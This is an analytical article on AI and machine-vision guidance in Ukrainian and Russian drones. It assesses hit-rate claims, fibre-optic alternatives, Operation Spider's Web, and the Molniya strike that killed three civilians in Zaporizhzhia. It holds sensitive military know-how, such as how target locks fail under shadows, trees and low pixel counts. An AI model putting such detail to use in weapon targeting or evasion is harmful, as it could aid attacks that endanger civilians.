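Similar software existed in civilian products long before the war. The American company Skydio, which has sent about 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, started in 2014 with consumer drones that followed athletes, according to CSIS. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares last-mile guidance to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

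The newer systems add some recognition. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law showed CSIS a module in which one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Azhnyuk says his drones' software is very different from "the kind of AI that sits on those data centers that power Claude".

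### How the lock fails

A tracker that compares image patches can lose its target when the target's appearance changes. If a truck drives under a tree, for example, the tracker may start following the tree. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that shadows and treelines cause this problem, and that his neural network's main improvement is recognising a vehicle as it passes through them.

A National Guard drone commander who goes by Michael told Hambling that his unit's tests of the technology were "quite inconclusive", because it locked on only when the target was easy to distinguish from its background. Targets were harder to distinguish in summer. He thought the feature would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads, where the background is plain.

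Distance makes all of this worse. "If the target is only a few pixels in size, detection reliability drops quickly", a National Guard programmer known as Jack says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. If a camera has a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a six-metre truck is only four pixels long. At 100 metres the same truck is 19 pixels long, but by then the drone may be well inside a portable jammer's range and the pilot may already have lost the picture. A zoom lens puts more pixels on the target but shows less of the ground, which makes the target harder to find.

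Most FPV drones have had cheap analogue cameras with poor resolution, so upgrading the camera matters as much as upgrading the software. Good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive.

Even when the lock holds, the drone may not destroy its target. Operators told CSIS that the software hits within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at a weak point. Skilled FPV pilots aim for the thin armour at the back of the turret. A strike on the front counts as a hit but may leave the tank able to drive away.

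### The 80% figure

The best-known evidence for last-mile guidance comes from the same CSIS study, which reports that the technology raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. CSIS says several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates.

But these are estimates from interviews, not counts of launches and hits, and some of the interviewees sell the technology. The reduction in drones per target is not independent evidence either, because an interviewee could have calculated it from the success rates. If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is five to ten at 10–20% and 1.25–1.4 at 70–80%.

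CSIS also describes the gain as three to four times, which fits only the upper end of its starting range. A rise from 20% to 70 or 80% is a gain of that size, but a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. Compared with the 30–50% hit rate of highly skilled pilots, the gain is 1.4 to 2.7 times. The software may therefore help new pilots most, which would be valuable to an army short of trained people. According to CSIS, pilots can learn to use it in as little as half an hour.

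It's also unclear what the 70–80% is a percentage of. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot can lock on to anything, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit, then the success rate is 75% of locks but 45% of launches. A maker could honestly quote the 75%, but a commander deciding how many drones to order would need the 45%.

Much the same number had been in circulation for some time before the CSIS study:

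| Who gave the figure | When | Without the software | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, to Reuters | July 2024 | 30–50%; new pilots 10% | 80%, a forecast |
| Developers, reported by Forbes | Around the end of 2024 | None given | 80% |
| People CSIS interviewed | Published March 2025 | 10–20%; skilled pilots 30–50% | 70–80% |
| Azhnyuk, about one brigade | Undated | 20% | 80%, a preliminary result |

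The agreement might mean that 80% is about right, or a forecast could have spread by word of mouth through a small industry, becoming a sales claim and then accepted fact. Michael disputed the claim that the software beats people, telling Hambling that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80%. That is well above what anyone else reports for unaided pilots, so he may have been thinking of how such a pilot does on a good day.

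Hits are hard to count because the software is most useful when jamming has cut the video, so the pilot can't see what happened and another drone has to get close enough to film the result. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian software company, acknowledged this to Reuters. By November 2024 his company had sold over 15,000 copies of its guidance software and delivered over 10,000. He said that three tanks had definitely been destroyed, along with many supply targets. Presumably there were other hits that nobody could confirm, and units had probably not yet used many of the copies.

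Others in the industry were less enthusiastic. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, told Hambling that machine vision was not developing as fast as the company had expected. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian developer who had tested such drones for almost two years and in May 2025 called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but pilots struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. Moving targets caused trouble, and FPV cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres.

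That contradicts some of what makers told CSIS a few months earlier. The company ZIR, for example, said its module found and locked on to targets by itself from a kilometre away. Both accounts could be accurate, since they may involve different cameras and drones, and the developer may have been describing a typical module on a bad day while ZIR described its best on a clear one. Still, a developer who criticises the technology has less reason to exaggerate than a company selling a module.

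### Few drones had it in 2024

Last-mile guidance could not have had much effect on the war as a whole in 2024, whatever its true hit rate. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built, and ordered the first 3,000 in November. CSIS describes the two million as built in one place and as contracted in another, but the share is tiny either way.

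The 10,000 is probably an undercount, since NORDA Dynamics alone had sold more copies than that to drone makers, and some units buy their own equipment. But even several times 10,000 would have been a small share of the total. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025.

### Cables instead of software

Both armies had meanwhile found another way round jamming. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of very thin glass cable that unwinds behind it. Video and commands travel along the cable, so there is no radio link to jam. The drone can also fly behind a hill without losing contact with its pilot.

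Guiding a weapon through a cable needs no vision software and is an old idea. The American TOW anti-tank missile, which entered service in 1970, trails wires back to its launcher. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian fibre-optic drones began to cause Ukraine serious difficulties in mid-2024. Russian developers probably turned to them to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The automatic lock on Russia's Lancet drones had been malfunctioning that winter, and in one video a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

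Ukraine had similar reasons for turning to fibre-optic drones. In the summer of 2024, one manufacturer's chief executive said that the guidance algorithms were too weak, and that the Russians were jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones at launch. Last-mile guidance can't help at that stage because the pilot has not yet seen anything to lock on to, but a cable works from launch. By May 2025 a Ukrainian company commander was saying that his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones, and the government was racing to catch up with Russian production.

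A cable also gives the pilot a clear picture right up to impact, which makes it possible to spot a decoy, call off the attack or aim at a weak point. But the drone can fly no further than the length of its cable, which was commonly 10 to 20 kilometres by 2025. A longer cable weighs more and leaves less capacity for explosives. Cables also snag on trees and break, and the spool adds to the price. Each drone still needs its own pilot until it strikes, so cables don't ease a shortage of pilots.

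Fibre-optic drones show that much of the benefit people attribute to AI drones comes from beating jamming, which can be done without AI.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones hidden in trucks. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the service, says his agents brought 150 FPV drones into Russia and took them to the airfields in small wooden houses. According to Horowitz's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare*, Ukraine said it used 117 of them and hit 41 aircraft, including a third of the bombers Russia uses to launch cruise missiles. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* also puts the number struck at more than 40. The number destroyed is smaller and still disputed.

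Many people credited AI for Operation Spider's Web. The strongest claim is in Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, which describes human operators flying the drones towards the bombers, with an autonomous system ready to take over if the signal lagged or failed. It says developers had trained this system on images of the bombers to recognise the best points to hit, and that the drone accelerated and struck when the camera view matched the stored target. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) repeats reports that the training images came from old Russian aircraft in museums.

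The Security Service itself made a more limited claim. In a statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes, it said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". Each warhead then went off automatically after the drone touched its target.

None of that requires modern AI. An autopilot can follow a planned route, and a simple contact fuse can set off a warhead. Chatham House reports that the drones navigated with ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which kept them on course when pilots briefly lost the signal. The bombers were parked in the open and hadn't moved, so a drone on a good course might hit one without recognising it. A statement like this one could describe either a detector trained to find a bomber's fuel tanks or a hobby autopilot following a planned route.

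The published video better supports the second reading. Janes noticed a display showing flight between preset points, and thought operators had probably taken manual control near the aircraft. *We have the technology*, Winberg's article in a Swedish journal of war sciences, uses the operation as an example of a success that people on social media were too quick to attribute to AI. Winberg found that drones followed planned routes with satellite guidance and that pilots steered them into valuable targets.

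However, video can't rule out that the AI fallback was used. A drone that had lost its signal would have stopped sending pictures, so the public would expect to see the strikes that pilots flew by hand. To show that software had chosen where to hit, the Security Service would have to publish flight records or footage from another drone. It would also have to say how many drones it meant by "some".

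Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that after the attack the Russians painted their planes differently and laid tyres on them to confuse drones that use machine learning. This suggests they took the threat seriously, but they had been laying tyres on bombers since 2023, and their fears are not evidence of what the software did that day.

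The operation's success depended mostly on getting the drones close to the bombers, which were up to 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. That relied on agents, trucks, drivers who may not have known what they were carrying, and the surprise of an attack from inside Russia.

### How common the software was by late 2026

Last-mile guidance became much more common over the next year. The Kyiv Independent, in an article online by June 2026, calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of last-mile guidance. The low price makes that plausible. The Fourth Law's module costs about $70, and CSIS had given a range of $50 to $100. In late October 2026, NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the company's Lupynis drone, whose software flies the last 500 metres after a person picks the target.

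The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons*, from August 2026, reports that more than 70 systems using AI and computer vision were in combat use and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies made AI-enabled drones. These figures do not give the share of drones with such software. The ministry wants all front-line drones to have it, so some evidently did not.

A month later the ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the increase is hard to interpret. Defence minister Fedorov counted about 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025, according to Resilience Media, or roughly 68,000 a month. A tenfold rise from 300 AI-guided strikes in January would bring them to about 4% of that monthly average, while the same rise from 5,000 would bring them to nearly three-quarters.

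The same announcement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, contains the best test results so far. Brave1 is the government's defence technology agency. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies got the two hits needed to pass.

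If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

A company with a 50% hit rate would pass half the time, and one with a 76% hit rate would pass about 85% of the time, close to the six in seven that did. The result therefore fits a hit rate of 70–80% quite well, but with only seven companies it also fits somewhat lower or higher rates. Even if every company had a hit rate of only 50%, at least six of the seven would pass about one time in 16.

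This is better evidence than the interviews, because the ministry set everyone the same task and observed the results. It also suggests progress since May 2025, when the developer complained about moving targets and about cameras that were useless at 500 metres. But the ministry doesn't mention jamming, decoys or trees, and these were fairly large drones, with room for a better camera. The hit rate would be lower at the front, where some drones never get near a target, but nobody has published how much lower.

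The only hit rate reported for a particular unit seems to come from Azhnyuk, who told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's rate had risen from 20% to 80%. He did not name the brigade and called the figure preliminary. His numbers need checking, because he has also told NPR that a big lead in capability can make an army "10,000 times more effective". Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent she suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

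Larger drones may account for a growing share of AI-guided strikes. The American-made Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, far beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months to early September 2026, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). These figures come from one unnamed defence source and don't include a hit rate. But if they are right, Ukraine used as many Hornets in one summer as the total number of AI-enhanced drones it began buying in 2024.

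### How far drones find their own targets

In ordinary last-mile guidance, the pilot still recognizes the target. Ukrainian companies have been trying to build drones that can do this themselves, but accounts of their progress vary widely.

In autumn 2025, deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said that no fully autonomous system existed yet, though Ukraine had partly implemented one in some devices, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Azhnyuk thought there could be thousands of fully autonomous systems by the end of 2026. Early in 2026, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that drones could navigate, detect targets, choose them and strike without a pilot as separate abilities, but that no drone yet combined all four.

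An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. The software had been trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields but still missed many of them. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty. He was showing the percentages above each vehicle on his screen. Those look like confidence values, which don't measure how often the software is right.

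The ministry's own detector finds 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the drone video that reaches Ukraine's battle-management system, fewer items than a careful person would find, and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry doesn't give the detector's false alarm rate. This software runs on the ground, but companies can train their own models on the same collection of five million labelled frames, five times what Project Maven was aiming for in its first months.

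By October 2026 some soldiers were enthusiastic. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, headlined its report on AI at the front "Found, hit. Already without an operator". The report quotes someone praising software that detects a target from a kilometre away, when a person may not see it at all, and marks it with a little square. The quotation describes less than the headline implies, because the software points out a target to a pilot, who may still be the one who decides to attack.

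The ministry insisted in both August and September that a human makes the final decision, but that policy doesn't mean the software couldn't choose. Azhnyuk told NPR that his technology can be used to choose a target autonomously, while the head of his testing team said that humans select the targets and that the company has safeguards. Since the drone already carries a detector, human and autonomous target selection may differ by one step in the software.

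Long-range drones are harder to classify. In early 2025, operators still manually flew the Lyutyi, Ukraine's main weapon against Russian oil refineries, for most of its final approach, after studying a 15- to 20-page mission plan. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the ministry was describing drones whose onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting" once they reach a designated area. If targeting means finding the refinery tank that planners chose, the drone works like an improved Tomahawk. If it means looking for any suitable target in the area, the drone is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance of Ukraine soon allowing long-range drones to choose their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities.

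The Kyiv Independent also describes a test of a method that would avoid the problem. An expensive American reconnaissance drone, the V-BAT, photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. The attack drone wandered for about 20 minutes when rain blurred its camera, then recovered. A person had chosen the car, so the drone was looking for one particular target instead of a class of targets. This was only a test, and an enemy vehicle might drive off between the two flights.

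Software has taken over more of the work against targets in the air than against those on the ground. Ukraine sends small interceptor drones against the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at its cities. According to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*, a Ukrainian news agency's report from June 2026, one company has automated 95% of the process from launch to destruction, and its system has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator still selects the target, but false alarms are much less of a problem than in a search of a valley, because few harmless objects in the sky look like a Shahed.

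Software can't identify many of the people and vehicles on the ground as friend or enemy. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the cheap cameras behind most of Ukraine's training data let a model distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. The company DevDroid makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and follow people automatically. One of its staff, Vadym, told the BBC that the guns don't fire automatically because soldiers on both sides may be wearing the same uniform.

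## Russian drones from the KUB and Lancet to the Molniya

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its arms makers were already advertising drones that could find targets by themselves. The first well-documented deaths from a Russian drone that picked its own aim point came in July 2026. In the years between, reporters and officials often claimed more for the software than their evidence supported.

### The KUB-BLA and its press releases

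In March 2022, photographs of crashed or shot-down drones in Ukraine appeared on Telegram and Twitter. The drones seemed to be KUB-BLAs, loitering munitions with a wingspan of 1.2 metres and three kilograms of explosive. They are made by ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Russian arms company Kalashnikov. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) quoted ZALA's promise of "intelligent detection and recognition of objects by class and type in real time", but said nobody knew whether the drone had worked that way in Ukraine.

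Gregory Allen complained in his 2022 commentary for CSIS that other outlets repeated the story without that caveat. By the end of the month, Fortune had published its own version, *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (Kahn, 2022), which opened with a KUB-BLA lying unexploded on a Kyiv street.

Allen traced the claim to two of the manufacturer's press releases. The one about recognising objects advertises drones to industry and agriculture, and never mentions the KUB-BLA or any military use. The other announced the KUB-BLA in 2019 and says its target coordinates are either entered by an operator or taken from the "payload targeting image". Many readers took that phrase to mean AI, but Allen pointed out that it would equally describe an operator picking a target from the drone's video, which is how the nearly identical Israeli Orbiter 1K works.

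He also argued that Kalashnikov would hardly have kept quiet about succeeding, since it had boasted about the KUB-BLA's use in Ukraine and had talked openly about wanting weapons run by neural networks. The company's silence is fairly good evidence because it was trying to sell the drone abroad, though arguments from silence are often weak. Michael Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told WIRED that makers of such drones often advertise them as autonomous when they really steer towards a target that a person has identified.

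Allen did expect the situation to change, because the war was supplying the good pictures of NATO equipment that Russia had lacked for training. An unnamed Russian military source had told the news agency RIA Novosti that reconnaissance drones would receive a digital catalogue of NATO vehicles in visible light and infrared.

### The Lancet's automatic lock

Kalashnikov made a stronger claim about the Lancet, a loitering munition with two sets of X-shaped wings, calling it "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Russian forces had already used it in Syria, but by remote control.

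A 2023 video appeared to show a Lancet with a new ability to lock on to a target. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator holds an object inside a large square on the screen, a green border closes round it, and the message "target acquired" appears. The crosshair then stays on the object until the drone hits it. This is last-mile guidance, since the operator found the object before the software locked on to it.

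The lock did not always hold. A video released in late January 2024 shows a Lancet swerving from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris. A simple tracker could easily make this mistake because it doesn't identify the object it is following. A detector trained on vehicles might have caught the error. The video doesn't show which kind of software the drone had.

Two weeks later the journalist David Hambling noticed that the words "target locked" and the box around the target had disappeared from recent Lancet videos. He concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and then withdrawn it. Breaking Defense asked three specialists about his analysis for *The revolution that wasn’t*, and all three found it plausible. One of them, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, had already called the Lancet's advertised autonomy unverified. Another, Alexander Kott, a former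 chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, said it was hard to know for certain and doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

There are other possible explanations. ZALA might have changed the display but not the guidance, or Russian units might have posted different videos that fortnight. Breaking Defense adds that a box on the screen could have highlighted the target for the operator without steering the drone.

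The feature seems to have returned in another form. SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI* reports that the Lancet's display later began to show the names of vehicles in place of "target lock". This suggests that ZALA had added a detector, which would be a technical advance over a tracker, but the labels don't show whether the operator or the software chose the vehicle.

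The Lancet did a lot of damage throughout. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* credits it with a dramatic effect on the battlefield, including hits on Western armoured vehicles and artillery. It also repeats the claim that Lancets can identify and attack targets autonomously in groups. But Ukrainian officials observed that Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were in the air, which suggests that those drones found many of the targets. If Hambling was right, Russia switched off the automatic lock and kept using the weapon, so the lock can't be the main reason for its reputation. Nobody has published hit rates from before and after the lock was switched off that would show how much it contributed.

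### The V2U

On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare saw six Russian drones flying together, with wings in different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. They could fly up to 80 kilometres and reportedly detected, classified and selected targets themselves, without an operator approving the strike.

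The description closely fits the V2U, whose components Ukrainian military intelligence made public three weeks later. The agency called the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" its key feature (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin, a small board that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and video processing.

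The V2U's navigation is easier to work out than its targeting. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI-driven drone used by Russia in Sumy poses new threat* (2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found only one satellite-navigation module in the drone and inferred that Russia had probably given up on satellite signals because of Ukrainian jamming. The agency suggested that the drone compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, as the Tomahawk did. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) distinguishes this from the claims of Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government. Beskrestnov thought that the drone also used a downward-pointing laser sensor to match the shape of the terrain, and said the Russians were teaching it to dodge Ukrainian interceptor drones.

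The evidence that the V2U selected its own targets was thinner. Ukrainian intelligence described an ability, as the UN panel had with the Kargu-2 in Libya, but did not document a particular attack in which the software chose the target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the drone also had a two-way connection through the mobile-phone network, so an operator could have watched the video and approved strikes. The New York Times later found that on some V2U flights a person picked the target and the software handled only the last stretch. Russia may have used the drone both ways, which would make it hard to tell from a wreck whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

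### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, died.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that Russia produces in large numbers. Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that no pilot had been flying it. According to the Ukrainian officials and drone experts he interviewed, operators had programmed it to go to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software would choose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to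 recognise.

Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by a Russian news site in exile, lists what led them to their conclusion:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
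- The drones carried Jetson Orin boards.
- The board in the drone that struck the city had no encryption. Investigators could see pictures of terrain stored on it, and code that showed which types of object the software would attack.

Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia since May. On 3 July Beskrestnov had reported that a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). He thought Russia was using V2U flights to train the neural network.

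### Could the drone have flown to fixed coordinates?

A drone doesn't need AI to fly without a pilot. Simple autopilots have flown aircraft to preset coordinates for decades, and a drone doing that would have no antenna for an operator and send no signals. DroneXL considers this alternative but argues that such a drone wouldn't need a Jetson.

That answer leaves out a further possibility. The drone might have used its computer only to navigate, by matching the ground below against stored pictures, and then dived at a point that a person had marked in advance. In that case it would have been a small, cheap Tomahawk. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that some Molniyas already navigate this way with a module called Susanin, which runs on a much less powerful computer. Here is how each piece of evidence bears on the three explanations:

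| Evidence | Flew to fixed coordinates | Matched pictures to reach a fixed point | Chose its own aim point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna, no radio signals | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Jetson board | Hard to explain | More power than the job needs | Fits |
| Stored pictures of terrain | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| Code with types of object to attack | Hard to explain | Hard to explain | Fits |
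| Crash into a wall | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The code is the strongest evidence of self-targeting. The other evidence rules out a pilot and makes the simplest autopilot unlikely, but it would look much the same if the drone only matched pictures. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, told Kramer that the board was "the best proof" of Russian experiments with self-targeting drones. The board is the easiest part to show to outsiders, but it is weaker proof than the code.

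Outsiders haven't been able to check the code. The Times reporters saw two other drones that had not exploded and photographed the boards inside. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that these were Jetson Orins, which verifies only the hardware. Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The Ukrainian investigators don't seem to have published the code, or any flight record showing that the software had picked out a tank before the crash. The recognition software may have been on board but inactive during that flight.

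Ukrainian officials probably didn't invent this, though they have an interest in drawing attention to Russian autonomous weapons. They showed hardware to reporters, described specifically what the software contained, and had been reporting the same combination of parts before anyone died. Bondar, who is sceptical of much of the talk about AI in Ukraine's own drones, accepted their account and called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

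The Zaporizhzhia case is much stronger than the Libyan one because investigators have the victims' names, the place and date of the attack, wreckage, and software that they could read. The UN panel had none of these for an attack by a Kargu-2.

### What the operators chose and what the software chose

The Molniya was less clearly an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition than most headlines imply. Its operators selected a particular petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only chose which part of it to hit, much as Brimstone chooses its point of impact on a tank, and the drone was arguably semi-autonomous. If the propane tank was the target, the software selected it by recognising a class of object, and the drone was autonomous.

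If the drone would have attacked another propane tank on the way, perhaps one behind someone's house, it was choosing targets, but if it would have ignored that tank, it was attacking a place someone else had chosen. No public account makes clear which it would have done. Militarnyi writes that operators had designated "an area or target", which is consistent with either.

People chose to attack a civilian petrol station, and the three victims died because the drone couldn't get around a building. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building or called off the attack, although pilots also hit obstacles.

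In Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), Anna Nadibaidze, who studies Russian military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that calling the drone a "killer robot" misses what matters about the strike. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, was more pessimistic, telling Kramer that in a few years "we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie".

Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed, according to DroneXL. That period includes 6 July, so the drone used that day probably caused three of the four deaths. Nobody has said how many of the 54 hits came from drones without pilots, so the total can't be used to measure how well the software works. Even if it could, a failed approach that kills three bystanders would have to count as a miss.

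### What kind of software this is

The software reportedly navigates by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground, then uses a detector to look for objects of certain types. Both techniques predate large language models. If the detector's list includes "propane tank" but not "person", people standing beside the tank don't affect its output.

The Molniya's software, as the investigators describe it, can't represent a question such as whether there are civilians near a tank. A user could ask a large model that question about a picture, though the answer might not be reliable and a weapon might not act on it.

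The hardware doesn't completely rule out a large model. The Jetson in Russia's new S-71M missile has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a small model that handles images and text, though slowly for a weapon in its final dive. Investigators found a set of object types in the Molniya's code, and nobody has reported finding anything like a language model, which suggests the drone carried an ordinary detector.

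Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Developers can make thousands of simulated pictures of a petrol station from every angle without photographing one from the air. But artificial images had misled American testers mainly about false alarms, so a Molniya trained this way might be quite good at finding propane tanks but also attack many other things. Colonel Minaiev thought the Russians were flying the tests to find and fix the system's mistakes.

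In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) writes that Russia may have been the first to kill civilians with a self-targeting drone, even though it is far behind in the most advanced AI models. He attributes this to Russia's investment in narrower uses of machine learning, which he thinks have made it a leader in applying the technology to war.

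The first part of this seems right, and it is some of the best evidence that a country can make a weapon autonomous without having good large models. His claim about leadership is more doubtful. Nadibaidze judges that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI, though she doesn't think this makes Russia less of a threat. Russia may also have been more willing to let the software choose. Allen warned in 2022 that autonomous weapons depend less on advanced AI than on a willingness to delegate decisions to machines. Molfar and AIN make almost the same point about current drones, writing that no technical barrier keeps software that suggests a target for approval from attacking it without approval.

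Recent AI could still have helped Russian developers write the drones' software. Nadibaidze describes how Russian weapons developers obtain Western chatbots as well as chips, despite sanctions. A programmer could use a chatbot to write or debug a detector's code without leaving any trace on the drone. How much this has contributed to the Molniya is unknown.

The board is fairly new, and some of the credit belongs to it. Better chips have made an older kind of software practical on a cheap drone. Molfar and AIN write that cheaper computers can handle navigation and hold a lock on a chosen target, while boards like the Jetson Orin also let a drone detect and classify possible targets.

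### The same board in other weapons

By August 2026 Ukrainian investigators had found a Jetson Orin in four families of Russian weapons. The public evidence about each is very uneven:

| Weapon | Contact with an operator | What Ukrainians have made public besides the board |
|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Mobile-phone network | Signs of stored ground pictures; a statement that it selects targets |
| Shahed-136, MS series | Radio modem | A general's statement that it identifies targets by itself |
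| S-71M Monochrome missile | Not known | A statement that the board "may indicate" AI |
| Molniya, test version | None found | Stored ground pictures; a description of code with types of target |

Ukrainian forces shot down the Shahed in the Sumy region in June 2025. Khrystoforov (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* that it also had an infrared camera. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports a Ukrainian major general's claim that the drone picks out targets by itself. Militarnyi is more careful, writing that the board compares what the camera detects with stored models for "terminal guidance or automatic target selection". A person chooses the target in terminal guidance but not in automatic selection, so this wording leaves open the main question of whether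 the drone chooses its own targets.

On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson in the S-71M, a Russian air-launched cruise missile. It said the component "may indicate that artificial intelligence technologies are being implemented" (quoted in Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). That caution is appropriate, because a Jetson in a cruise missile could recognise targets, or it could do the same job as Tomahawk's computer in 1991 with far more computing power than the job needs.

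ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that the same announcement covered a seeker that Russia has begun fitting to its Geran-2 drones so they can find and strike air defences by their radar signals. The seeker received less attention than the Nvidia board. A Geran that homes in on any radar it can detect would be closer to an autonomous weapon than a missile that matches images, and like the Harpy of the 1980s, it would need no computer vision.

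Companies in many countries use Jetson boards. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* names the German arms company Helsing and the American drone maker Skydio among them. A Jetson board in a wreck therefore shows that the weapon could process video quickly, but not what it was looking for.

### How the boards reach Russia

Nvidia closed its Russian offices in 2022 and stopped selling there. The model of Nvidia board used in the S-71M came out a year later. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the board's markings show it was made in March 2025, long after the West had tightened its export controls.

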